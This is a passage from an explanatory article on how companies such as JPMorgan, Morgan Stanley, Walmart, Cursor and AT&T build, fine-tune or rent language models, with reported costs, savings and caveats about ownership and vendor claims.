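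### What named companies have built

Companies often describe an application as their own AI when they rent the model inside it. For example, JPMorgan introduced LLM Suite, its internal version of ChatGPT, in 2024, and CNBC reported in September 2025 that it used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bank's researchers have also adapted open-weight models. Their 2024 paper describes DocLLM, which uses the position of words on a page to read forms and invoices. They based the larger version on Meta's Llama 2. The paper is evidence that the bank can adapt models, but not that employees use DocLLM.

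Morgan Stanley's DevGen.AI is harder to classify. It turns old code in languages such as Cobol into plain English descriptions that programmers can use to rewrite the code. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) presents it as an in-house tool fine-tuned on the bank's own code, but The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Morgan Stanley had built it on OpenAI's GPT models. When a company fine-tunes a closed model, the model's developer normally keeps the parameters, so Morgan Stanley would own the tool and its code but not the model.

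The bank estimated that DevGen.AI had reviewed 9 million lines of code and saved its roughly 15,000 developers 280,000 hours, or about 19 hours each. PYMNTS repeated these figures in August 2026, but they cover only the first months of 2025. The same article cites a claim by Oumi, a startup that helps companies build specialized models, that general models can cost five to ten times more to run. Oumi has a commercial interest in that comparison, which doesn't cover the cost of building the specialized model.

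In October 2024 Walmart announced Wallaby, a group of language models for retail that it had trained on decades of its own data, mainly for services that customers use. Walmart didn't say whether it had trained the models from scratch or built on someone else's. It planned to use Wallaby alongside outside models.

Cursor, which makes coding tools, also trained a model for its own product. 观察者网 reports that Cursor started from a Chinese open-weight model and used Fireworks' servers to run the model during training. It rented this part of the infrastructure even though it has the specialists that most banks and retailers lack.

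AT&T wanted to sort summaries of customer service calls into about 80 categories. GPT-4 did this well but was slow and expensive, so AT&T's data scientists worked with the software company H2O.ai to train smaller open-weight models for the job. They reported in 2025 that the new system was 91% as accurate as GPT-4 at 35% of the cost, and that it processed a day's calls in under five hours instead of 15. The task suits a small model because it is narrow and repetitive, and one wrong label among thousands does little harm.

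AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, said in early 2026 that the company was using about 8 billion tokens a day. That is roughly 2.9 trillion a year, more than four times the threshold in the bank's example, though AT&T divides those tokens among many models, including rented ones.
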